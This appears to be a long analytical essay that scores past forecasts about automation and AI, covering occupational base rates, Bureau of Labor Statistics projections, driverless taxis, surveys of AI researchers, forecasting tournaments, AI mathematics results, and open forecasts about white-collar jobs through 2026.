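Of the 669 American occupations that Handel could follow consistently from 1999 to 2018, 101 shrank at a rate of 25% or more per decade. That gives a base rate of 15% against which to judge forecasts that an occupation will shrink quickly. The 101 occupations held only 9% of all jobs in 1999, because small occupations are more likely to change quickly than large ones.

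This base rate covers declines from every cause, including trade and offshoring, so the rate for declines caused by machines must be lower. Because it is an average rate over 19 years, it may also leave out occupations that had one bad decade and then recovered.

The occupations that writers on automation favoured as examples of endangered work were not noticeably more likely than others to shrink by a quarter between 2008 and 2018. Four of the 26 did, which is also 15%. With so few cases, though, the true difference could be fairly large in either direction.

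The base rate also shows how unusual a 47% loss of jobs would be. An occupation that shrinks by 25% in each of two decades loses 44% of its jobs (1 − 0.75 × 0.75), so a 47% loss in 20 years requires a decline of about 27% per decade. If Frey and Osborne's 47% is read as a forecast of job losses, jobs across the economy would have to disappear, on average, at a rate that only about one occupation in eight reached between 1999 and 2018.

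In those 19 years, 81 occupations lost more than 45% of their jobs. Together they lost 4.4 million jobs, or 3.8% of all jobs in 1999. Total employment in the 669 occupations rose by 17%.

The occupations that lost the most jobs mostly lost them to old technology. The number of typists and word processors fell by 80%, and the number of switchboard operators by 71%. Personal computers had spread through offices in the 1980s, but they were still eliminating typing jobs decades later. A technology can thus greatly affect an occupation long after forecasters have stopped writing about it.

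### Official projections and sudden breaks

Frey and Osborne objected that official projections rely on historical staffing patterns and so leave out breakthroughs. This is a fair criticism of the Bureau's method, which starts with population and the labour force, projects the size of the economy, divides the total among industries, and then divides each industry's jobs among occupations. The Bureau adjusts the last step for technology, but only at about the historical pace.

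The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in its projections for 2024 to 2034 that it also assumes full employment in the final year, to keep recessions from distorting the long-run picture. The projections therefore could not show mass unemployment, whatever the Bureau's economists thought of AI, so the projected total is not evidence against it.

The errors from 2008 to 2018 give the objection some support. The Bureau underestimated all four of the largest declines, by between 22 and 47 percentage points. Part of this was to be expected, because forecasters will have underestimated most outcomes that are picked out afterwards for being extreme. In a fairer test, which covers all 26 occupations and allows for the weak growth of the whole economy, 15 did worse than projected and 11 did better, which is only a slight bias.

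The projections for 2019 to 2029 have reached their halfway point, and the errors again go both ways.

| | Projected change, 2019–29 | Actual change by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs | +4% | +4% |
| Customer service representatives | −2% | −7% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | +10% | +11% |
| Interpreters and translators | +20% | −3% |

Total employment grew as much in five years as the Bureau had expected in ten. Employment in customer service and translation, which consist largely of handling language, fell well short of the Bureau's projections. Paralegals also work mainly with language, but their employment had already passed the level projected for 2029.

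In its projections for 2024 to 2034, the Bureau names more than two dozen occupations that it expects AI to affect. The steepest decline it projects among them is 8.7%, for procurement clerks. It expects the number of customer service representatives to fall by 5.5% over the ten years, a smaller drop than in the previous five. The number of clerks who check and authorise credit fell by 64% between 1999 and 2018. About 12,000 were left in 2024, but the Bureau projects a further fall of 6%.

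The full set of projections covers a similarly narrow range. Procurement clerks rank 768th out of 832 occupations by projected growth, so the Bureau expects at most 64 occupations, or 8%, to shrink faster. Between 1999 and 2018, 28% of occupations shrank by at least 10% per decade. The narrow range isn't a mistake in itself, because best guesses should vary less than outcomes when nobody can foresee which occupations will have bad luck. But the actual change in an occupation projected to shrink by 5% will probably be quite different, even if AI causes no sudden break. If the average error from 2008 to 2018 is a guide, anything from a fall of 20% to a rise of 10% would be unsurprising.

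## Forecasts that put automation too late

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects occupations to change gradually, and many researchers have expected the same of AI. Driving shows that this expectation can be wrong, and that forecasters can easily overcorrect. In 2004 two economists used driving as an example of work that computers could not easily take over. By 2017 companies were promising driverless cars within a few years, but those forecasts were too early.

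### Driving from 2004 to 2026

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane described a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic. The driver has to take in many sights and sounds at once and guess what other people will do. Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering a set of rules that could reproduce this. They gave no date, so their view can't be scored, but it soon looked outdated. In March 2004 the best vehicle in a desert race for driverless cars covered about 7 miles of a course more than 140 miles long. Five vehicles finished a similar race the next year. In 2010 Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads, with a person at the wheel ready to take over.

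Companies then made the opposite mistake and forecast driverless cars too early. The roboticist Rodney Brooks tracked 21 company forecasts about driverless cars that had been made by March 2017. By the start of 2021, twelve had passed their dates without coming true (Brooks 2021, *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*). Five years later he counted twenty forecasts, of which eighteen were due and none had come true (Brooks 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*). Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none.

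If an unqualified "will" is treated as a 90% probability, each of the eighteen misses scores 0.81. The misses count as far fewer than eighteen independent tests, because the companies relied on similar technology and competed for the same investors.

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in some American cities. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, operated in five cities at the end of 2025 and 14 by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). One of the new cities was Denver, where snow is common. In October the company opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). In California alone it completed 1,528,823 rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, though its cars carried no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drove (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s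 California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage. The company Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request.

People still help Waymo's cars. Remote staff can tell a stuck car what to do, and gig workers earn about $20 for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dead traffic lights, but they sent so many requests for human confirmation that a backlog formed and stationary cars blocked junctions. In May 2026 Waymo took its cars off freeways after several safety incidents.

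No professional watches over every ride, so Waymo's service fits the definition of a deployment claim reasonably well. But the companies don't publish how often remote staff step in. Brooks mentions a common belief that they do so every few miles. If that is right, many rides include some human help.

### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks thought the expectations of 2017 were absurd, so on 1 January 2018 he published his own dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens before that year, so its date can be too late but never too early. A forecaster could build an excellent record by making only predictions of this kind and choosing nearby dates. Brooks also predicted that some things would happen *by* a certain year, and those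 predictions are a better test of whether he is too optimistic.

| Prediction of January 2018 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops in a major US city, not before 2022 | Correct |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere in part of a major US city, not before 2032 | About 8 years too late if remote help is allowed, otherwise open |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, not before 2028 | Open, probably correct |
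| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area between 2027 and 2031 | Open, probably too early |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027 | Brooks counts language models as a success |

The second prediction's score depends heavily on the definition. In January 2025, eight years before his predicted date, Brooks wrote that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this", but he does not count it because of the remote staff. If Waymo's service counts, the prediction would score 0.81 at 90% confidence. Brooks fairly applies the same strict definition when he marks the companies' forecasts as failures, but it helps him in both cases.

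Self-scoring has other problems. The date in the table's first row is 2022 in the 2021 scorecard but 2021 in the 2026 scorecard. The prediction is correct either way, but a change like this could matter in a closer case. Counting language models as "beyond deep learning" is also generous, because they are a form of deep learning.

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (mid-2026), Brooks declared the 50-city prediction correct 18 months early, this time allowing remote help. He expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026 and thought it could not grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo had already reached 14 by September, so it would need to grow less than fourfold to reach 50. That still seems unlikely, but Brooks should have waited before declaring the prediction correct.

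### How to score a survey of AI researchers

Surveys offer a larger sample than one person's predictions, and they include forecasts that would otherwise have been forgotten. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers on when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay. Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with nearly the same questions.

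The usual summary of the researchers' forecasts is the median date, by which they collectively give a milestone a 50% chance of having happened. If these dates are well calibrated, about half the milestones should arrive before them. With 32 independent milestones, 11 to 21 early arrivals would be unsurprising. The Brier score can't test calibration here, because it is the same for every 50% forecast, whether or not the milestone arrives by then.

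Comparing how many forecasts were too early with how many were too late is fair only once all the forecast dates have passed. If a milestone forecast for 2050 arrives in 2026, the forecast has already proved too late. But nobody can show that a forecast for 2050 was too early until that year has passed, so a count made before then will overstate the share of forecasts that were too late.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander graded the 2016 survey in 2023 and found that six milestones came sooner than the median forecast date and six came later or were overdue. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, progress was slower than expected in games and robotics and faster in language and programming.

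The 2022 survey looked much worse. By 2023, nine milestones had arrived before their median dates. None could yet have arrived after its median date, because the earliest was 2024, but the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, reached five milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years. Three others had happened before the survey began. For example, an AI had beaten a poker champion in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027.

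The table gives median dates for some of the milestones. The 2016 and 2023 dates come from the survey papers, including *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The 2022 dates are Alexander's and were calculated differently, so small changes between columns may mean nothing.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
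| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have played | 2034 | 2032 | | Not reached by 2023 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2025 | | 2023 |
| Write simple Python programs from a specification | 2024 | 2025 | | 2021 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2027 | | 2025 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2037 | 2045 | Partly reached by 2026 |
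| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | Not asked | Not asked | 2050 | 2026 |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than people | 2027 | | | Open |
| Do the same for retail sales | 2031 | | | Open |
| Do the same for surgery | 2053 | | | Open |

The Go forecast was about a program that learns from about 50,000 games, roughly as many as the champion Lee Sedol had played. People sometimes cite the forecast as a spectacular error because Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee in March 2016, two months before the first survey, but AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games.

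The accuracy of the essay forecast depends on how the answers are averaged. Alexander gives its 2016 median as 2023, which would make it exactly right, while the survey paper gives 2026, three years too late. Individual answers varied so widely that different averages can disagree. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) shows that one group of 26 researchers in the 2016 survey gave dates for human-level translation between 2 and 40 years away. The median was 7 years and the mean almost 11.

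Second-hand reports can also misstate a survey's findings. In the 2022 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that surgeons' work could be fully automated within 50 years. A chart note in HolonIQ's *How likely are different occupations to be fully automated* (2023) presents this as a forecast that half of surgeons' roles may be automated.

### Every task and every occupation

Grace and colleagues also asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. But the researchers asked about occupations gave dates many decades later.

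| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap between the 50% dates | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues assigned each person one of the two questions at random, so the gap must come from how they asked the questions. Before the question about all occupations, they asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had people name a job that would be among the last to be automated. This may have made people think of the jobs that are hardest to automate. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have estimated when employers would actually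 replace workers, although both questions told them to consider only what was feasible. Grace and colleagues don't know which of these mattered most.

Another change of wording also had a large effect. In 2023, half the researchers gave the year in which the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50%. The other half estimated the chance for certain fixed years. The 50% date was 17 years away by the first method and 34 years away by the second. The 2047 date combines both sets of answers.

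The question's wording moved the answers by decades, which would not have happened if most of these researchers had a firm view about when machines would do everything. Alexander suspects that many picked a number of years that sounded reasonable, such as five for something fairly hard. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone's expected date moved three years further into the future. It would have moved six years if people had kept naming the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to the same date.

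### Forecasting tournaments

Superforecasters, who have done unusually well in past forecasting tournaments, have practice at forecasting that AI researchers may lack, but they often know less about AI. In 2021 a group of them forecast how well the best AI model would do by June 2022 on two benchmarks, MMLU and MATH. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and MATH consists of problems from high-school math competitions.

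| Benchmark | Best score when the benchmark appeared | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |

Planned Obsolescence reports that the superforecasters thought a score above 20% on MATH was extremely unlikely. Jacob Steinhardt, the machine learning professor who organised the contest, had expected even slower progress. His 2022 forecasts of the following year's scores were much more accurate. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, where the 50th would be his central guess.

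A larger test came from a tournament on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. For each question, Prieto looked up the probability forecasters had given to results lower than the actual one. Across all the questions together, these probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected if forecasters have no bias.

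Despite this balance, the forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the value of technology companies. Some questions were only loosely connected with AI progress, such as those about the world's fastest supercomputers, which scientists use mostly for simulations.

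The tournament's forecasts were only a little better than guessing. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score in which higher is better, and someone who treats every result in the allowed range as equally likely gets 0. The forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site, and about 70% of them scored above 0. Forecasts on questions that took about two years to resolve scored no worse than those on questions that took less than one.

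In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute compared superforecasters with experts in a tournament with 169 participants, covering AI, nuclear weapons, energy and other subjects. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. On the AI questions, however, superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki. Single forecasts at those probabilities would get Brier scores of 0.82 and 0.57, so both groups would have done better by always saying 50%. The experts were closer, but a few AI questions that depend on the same technology are weak evidence about which group will do better next time.

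### Research mathematics

The surveys' largest errors so far were in mathematics. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In November, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam contest, in which the best student scored 90. Researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected AI to match the best Putnam contestants in about 2050. By 2022 the expected date was 2027, only two years too late.

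In the 2023 survey, researchers estimated when AI would solve a long-standing problem without more input from people. One example was any of the seven Millennium Prize problems, of which mathematicians had solved only one. The median forecast was 27 years, or 2050. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The forecast was about 24 years too late.

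A mathematician disputes who deserves credit for the method, so it is less clear how much the agents relied on earlier human work. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, fits the survey's wording less well. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided the approach and found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, in November 2026. The community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it the next day.

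The forecast about theorems fit for top journals is harder to judge. AI has now proved theorems that any journal would publish, but the milestone requires it to routinely choose and prove such theorems itself. People chose the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis long ago. The researchers expected AI to reach this milestone about five years before it solved a famous problem, but it may have solved the famous problem first.

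### Why these forecasts were too late

Levy and Murnane's example illustrates a more general argument about *tacit knowledge*, which people use but can't put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up the idea in 1966 as "we can know more than we can tell". The argument is that programmers have to write down the rules a machine will follow, and nobody can write down rules for something they can't explain. On this view, driving, recognising a face and judging whether a patient looks ill would stay with people. The British GP who wrote of a "6th sense" was making the same argument.

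The argument held while programmers had to write the rules. It fails for machines that learn from examples, because a driver can show how to turn left without explaining it. But it still helps explain why driverless cars took longer than companies expected, since learning from examples works less well in situations that rarely occur. In November 2025, Brooks was waiting outside his house for a delivery when a Waymo car tried to squeeze past the truck, which had a nine-foot load sticking out. He had to walk toward the car three times to keep it back. A human driver would have understood the situation and turned around.

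The errors about benchmarks came from expecting recent trends to continue. Tacit knowledge can't explain them, because nobody thought multiple-choice questions were beyond machines in principle. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" found that larger models did only slightly better, and concluded that substantial progress would need new methods. About 18 months later, the best score on the dataset had risen from 7% to 50%.

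Forecasters may also have learned to expect too little change. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* points out that predicting no change works well until a sudden change happens. Suppose an upheaval has a 2% chance of happening each year. There is an 82% chance that none happens in ten years, in which case someone who always said 0% will have a better record than someone who correctly said 2%. Even in the long run, their average Brier scores would barely differ, at 0.0200 and 0.0196. The logarithmic score separates them better because it gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that then happens.

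People may also overestimate how hard their own work is to automate. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Computer and mathematical occupations were the most common group, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and health care with 56. Three years later, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and has solved famous problems in mathematics. These occupations could still be among the last to be automated, since people in them also choose problems and check results, but they no longer look like an obvious choice.

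### Capability and employment

Nearly all of these errors concern what machines can do, not how many people have jobs. The surveys and the benchmark tournaments were both about what would be feasible. A machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would not show that universities will employ fewer mathematicians. Metaculus forecasters who underestimated progress on benchmarks did not underestimate economic change.

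The official projections for translators and programmers are the clearest examples of forecasts that underestimated job losses, though offshoring probably explains much of the fall in programming jobs.

Driving may be the next test. Waymo's 51,000 rides a day in California must have replaced some work for human drivers, but some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home, and the company employs people to clean, charge and rescue its cars. Researchers could measure the effect on drivers by comparing their paid hours in cities Waymo entered early with those in similar cities it entered later.

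## Scoring the collected forecasts

The forecasts in the earlier sections did badly as a group. Fifteen of the 20 below predicted that something would happen by a certain date. Their wording implies an average probability of about 83%, but only three came true. How badly they did depends heavily on how a scorer reads the disputed cases.

### Twenty forecasts in one table

The table is an illustrative sample of forecasts, each with a date, an outcome and wording firm enough to convert into a probability. Most are included because somebody remembered them, so the results are not a success rate for forecasts in general.

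The probabilities follow the earlier conversion rules:

- 95% for "obvious"
- 90% for an unqualified "will" or for "very likely"
- 70% for "likely", "probably", "should" or "I think"
- 10% for "very unlikely" or a flat statement that something will not happen

Each probability is the chance of the event listed in the table, so sceptics have low probabilities. Zworykin and Lusted again get 70%. Most disputed outcomes count against the forecaster here, but Mitchell's and Khosla's count in their favour.

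| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Kind of claim | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurd, 1954 | Special translating machine ready | 1959 | Capability | 70% | No, disputed | 0.49 |
| ALPAC, 1966 | Sudden success in machine translation | 1976 | Capability | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Fred Brooks, 1986 | One development makes programmers ten times as productive | 1996 | Capability | 10% | No | 0.01 |
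| Mitchell, 2011 | Computers understand "quite a bit" about language | 2021 | Capability | 90% | Yes, disputed | 0.01 |
| Khosla, 2012 | Software more accurate than the average doctor | 2027 | Capability | 90% | Yes, disputed | 0.01 |
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning better than radiologists | 2021 | Capability | 95% | No, disputed | 0.90 |
| Erickson, 2016 | Software reports mammograms and chest X-rays | 2021 | Capability | 70% | No, disputed | 0.49 |
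| Musk, 2019 | A million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Deployment | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| Rodney Brooks, 2018 | Driverless taxis with fixed stops in a major US city | Before 2022 | Deployment | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Rodney Brooks, 2018 | Driverless taxis that stop anywhere in part of one | Before 2032 | Deployment | 10% | Yes, disputed | 0.81 |
| Maxmen, 1976 | No private medical practice | 2010 | Disappearance | 90% | No | 0.81 |
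| Maxmen, 1976 | No physicians | 2025 | Disappearance | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| Hinton, 2016 | No need for new radiologists | 2021 | Disappearance | 95% | No | 0.90 |
| Zworykin, 1962 | Central diagnostic computer in routine use | 2012 | Changed work | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Lusted, 1962 | Most of the health check done at home | 2000 | Changed work | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Schwartz, 1970 | Computers powerfully extend the doctor's intellect | 2000 | Changed work | 70% | No, disputed | 0.49 |
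| Schwartz and colleagues, 1987 | Great assistance to doctors well before 2000 | 1995 | Changed work | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Negroponte, 1994 | Stories written for machines that choose what to show | 2004 | Changed work | 90% | No, disputed | 0.81 |
| Susskind, 1996 | Lawyers rely on email and online research | 2016 | Changed work | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Changed work | 70% | No, disputed | 0.49 |

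"Changed work" includes the forecasts that computers would assist doctors. The scores take only four values, so the mean is easy to check:

(7 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.49 + 5 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.9025) / 20 = 8.865 / 20 = 0.44

The forecasters scored worse than either of two simple strategies would have. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. Always being certain that nothing would change would have scored 1 on each of the four events that happened and 0 on each of the other 16, a mean of 0.20.

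| Kind of claim | Forecasts | Mean Brier score | Always "no change" | Right | Too early | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 7 | 1.9225 / 7 = 0.27 | 0.29 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Deployment | 3 | 1.63 / 3 = 0.54 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disappearance | 3 | 2.5225 / 3 = 0.84 | 0.00 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Changed work | 7 | 2.79 / 7 = 0.40 | 0.14 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| All | 20 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 7 | 12 | 1 |

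"Too early" here includes events that may never happen, such as the end of physicians.

The table includes no employment claims, the kind of forecast that worries people most, because none in the sample had both a date that has passed and wording firm enough to score. Lynch and Khosla gave no deadline for theirs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives dates, but it publishes a best guess for each occupation without the probability that employment will fall.

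The five forecasts that something would *not* happen have a mean score of 0.17, against 0.53 for the 15 forecasts that something would happen. This doesn't show that sceptics are better forecasters, because four of the five only had to hold for about a decade or less, and sceptics who expect nothing to happen rarely give a date. The surveys of AI researchers contain many forecasts that were too late, but these can't correct the imbalance here because they are all 50% forecasts and so all score the same.

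### How much depends on the scorer's choices

| Choice | Forecasts | Mean Brier score | Always "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table | 20 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| "Obvious" means 80%, not 95% | 20 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Forecasts of change get the lowest probability in their range | 20 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Forecasts of change get five more years | 20 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Without Hinton and Musk | 17 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
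| Forecasts from the same talk, book or list count as one | 17 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| All 18 failed company forecasts about driverless cars added | 38 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Disputed outcomes favour the forecaster | 19 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Disputed outcomes count against the forecaster | 20 | 0.52 | 0.10 |

Reading "obvious" as a lower probability barely changes the result for the whole sample, because it affects only Hinton's two rows, where the score drops from 0.9025 to 0.64. But it lowers the mean for capability claims from 0.27 to 0.24, from slightly worse than a coin toss to slightly better.

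If every forecast had five more years to come true, at most three more would count as correct. Negroponte's score would fall from 0.81 to 0.01, and Erickson's and Amodei's from 0.49 to 0.09, reducing the total by 1.6. This is generous to Erickson and Amodei, because both outcomes would still be disputed. Five years is also a strange extension for a forecast that looked six months ahead. If each forecast period were extended by a tenth instead, probably none of the three would count as correct.

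Removing the best-known failures improves the mean but leaves it well above 0.25. Adding the driverless car companies worsens it by much more. Musk's row represents them in the main table because 18 near-copies of one mistake would otherwise make up almost half the sample.

The mean score depends most on how disputed outcomes are read. If Hinton meant single tasks such as detecting pneumonia, Amodei meant Anthropic's own code, and every other disputed outcome is also read in the forecaster's favor, the mean falls to 0.25. The forecasters then do as well as someone who always said 50%, and much better than someone who always said "no change". On these readings, nine of the 15 forecasts of change (60%) come true, still below the 83% they implied.

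Chance adds more uncertainty. The standard deviation of the 20 scores is 0.36, so the standard error of the mean is 0.36 / √20, or 0.08, and the 95% interval is about 0.28 to 0.61. If the forecasts overlap so much that they carry only as much information as 12 independent ones, the interval widens to about 0.22 to 0.67 and includes the coin toss. For the seven capability claims alone, the interval runs from 0 to about 0.6. All three disappearance claims failed, but that would happen one time in eight even if each had a 50% chance of coming true, and two of them come from the same book.

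The evidence for overconfidence is stronger. With 3 successes in 15 forecasts, the 95% interval for the true success rate is roughly 4% to 48%, far below 83%. These intervals account only for chance, not for how the forecasts were selected.

### What four open forecasts said

The best-known recent forecasts have not reached their deadlines, and people already repeat some of them in stronger words than the forecasters used.

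Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (28 May 2025) reported Amodei's forecast that "AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. These are the reporters' words, so it is unclear whether Amodei said "could". The article quotes him directly on a scenario in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs".

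Amodei has since changed his emphasis more than once, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10% and become far more productive. In June he argued that lasting job losses might be inherent in the technology. These later statements do not change the 2025 forecast or its deadline.

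Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made his forecast in a Financial Times interview in February 2026. He was talking about the tasks of people who work at a computer, such as lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him as saying that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" in 12 to 18 months. The headline of *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) changes this to "all white-collar work". Suleyman also predicted "human-level performance" on most or all professional tasks, but AI could reach that level without the tasks being automated.

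In a February 2025 television interview, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said that "great medical advice, great tutoring" would become "free, commonplace" over the next decade. He also said people would no longer be needed "for most things". The claim that AI would replace doctors and teachers comes from the headline of NBC DFW's *Bill Gates*, not from the quoted part of the interview. Free advice for everyone is compatible with more doctors, fewer doctors or the same number. The trials of GPT-4 and AMIE support the medical half of his forecast, at least for written cases and consultations by text. He had earlier expected OpenAI to need two or three years to build a model that could get a top score on a school biology exam, but it took a few months.

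On a podcast in January 2026, Peter Diamandis asked Musk when Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, would be a better surgeon than the best surgeons. "Three years," Musk replied, adding that he meant "at scale", according to The Independent's *Elon Musk says AI surgeons will be better than humans*. He expected there would "probably be more Optimus robots that are great surgeons" than human surgeons. Fortune (2026) gives 2030 as the date for this.

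The robot's slipping schedule is a reason to doubt the surgery forecast. In 2022 Musk suggested that production models might be available the next year, and in 2024 he was aiming to sell them in 2026. Later in January 2026 he predicted an "agonizingly slow" rollout (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*). The bioethicist Arthur Caplan told The Independent that the surgery forecast was "not credible", because patients vary so much and because comparing results would take years. The second reason is strong, since a trial of major surgery can easily last longer than three years. But Caplan also argued that robots still couldn't drive taxis safely through city streets, although Waymo was already doing so in five cities at the time.

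The table gives a proposed test for each forecast. It also includes a forecast by Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, who wrote in July 2026, "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now". He made an exception for increases with causes other than AI.

| Forecast | Deadline | Probability | Proposed resolution criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone, unemployment at 10–20% | 31 December 2030 | None if "could", 90% if "will" | The number of Americans aged 22 to 27 in white-collar occupations is at most half its level of May 2025, and unemployment reaches 10% in at least one month, both in the official household survey |
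| Suleyman: most computer-based tasks fully automated | August 2027 | 90% | In studies of American lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff, AI does over half of the work with nobody checking each case, weighted by the hours each task took in February 2026 |
| Gates: free medical advice and tutoring | 31 December 2035 | 90% | Free services match the average doctor and the average tutor in randomised trials, and at least half of American adults and pupils use them |
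| Musk: Optimus better than the best surgeons | 31 December 2029 | 90% | Optimus has fewer complications than leading surgeons in trials of several kinds of major surgery, with nobody controlling it |
| Musk: more such robots than surgeons | 31 December 2029 | 70% | Tesla's audited count of robots that meet this standard is higher than the number of surgeons worldwide |
| McCrory: unemployment not noticeably higher | July 2027 | 30% that it is higher | American unemployment is more than half a point above the 4.2% of June 2026, and rose most in the occupations that use AI most |

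### White-collar jobs by the end of 2026

Unemployment has moved away from Amodei's forecast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts the American rate at 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, it fell from 2.9% to 2.4%. For the overall rate to reach 10%, about 10 million more people would have to be out of work and looking for a job.

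The unemployment rate fell even though the share of adults with a job slipped from 59.6% to 59.3% over the year. People who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed, and the share of adults working or looking for work fell from 62.5% to 61.8%.

A November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, looks at jobs directly. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) gives the report's main figures. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to employers not hiring people, rather than laying them off.

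The shortfall is 4.5% of the expected total and the actual fall is about 2%, both small compared with the forecast. The shortfall also depends on the assumption that the earlier growth would have continued. As with junior developers, the decline began before AI could do most of the work. The researchers mention interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

But Amodei's forecast was about entry-level jobs, where the evidence is more worrying. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. In the economy as a whole, it hardly changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked beyond software in their payroll study, and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. The result held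 when they left out technology companies, which makes the end of the technology hiring boom a less likely explanation. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work itself rather than just assisting people.

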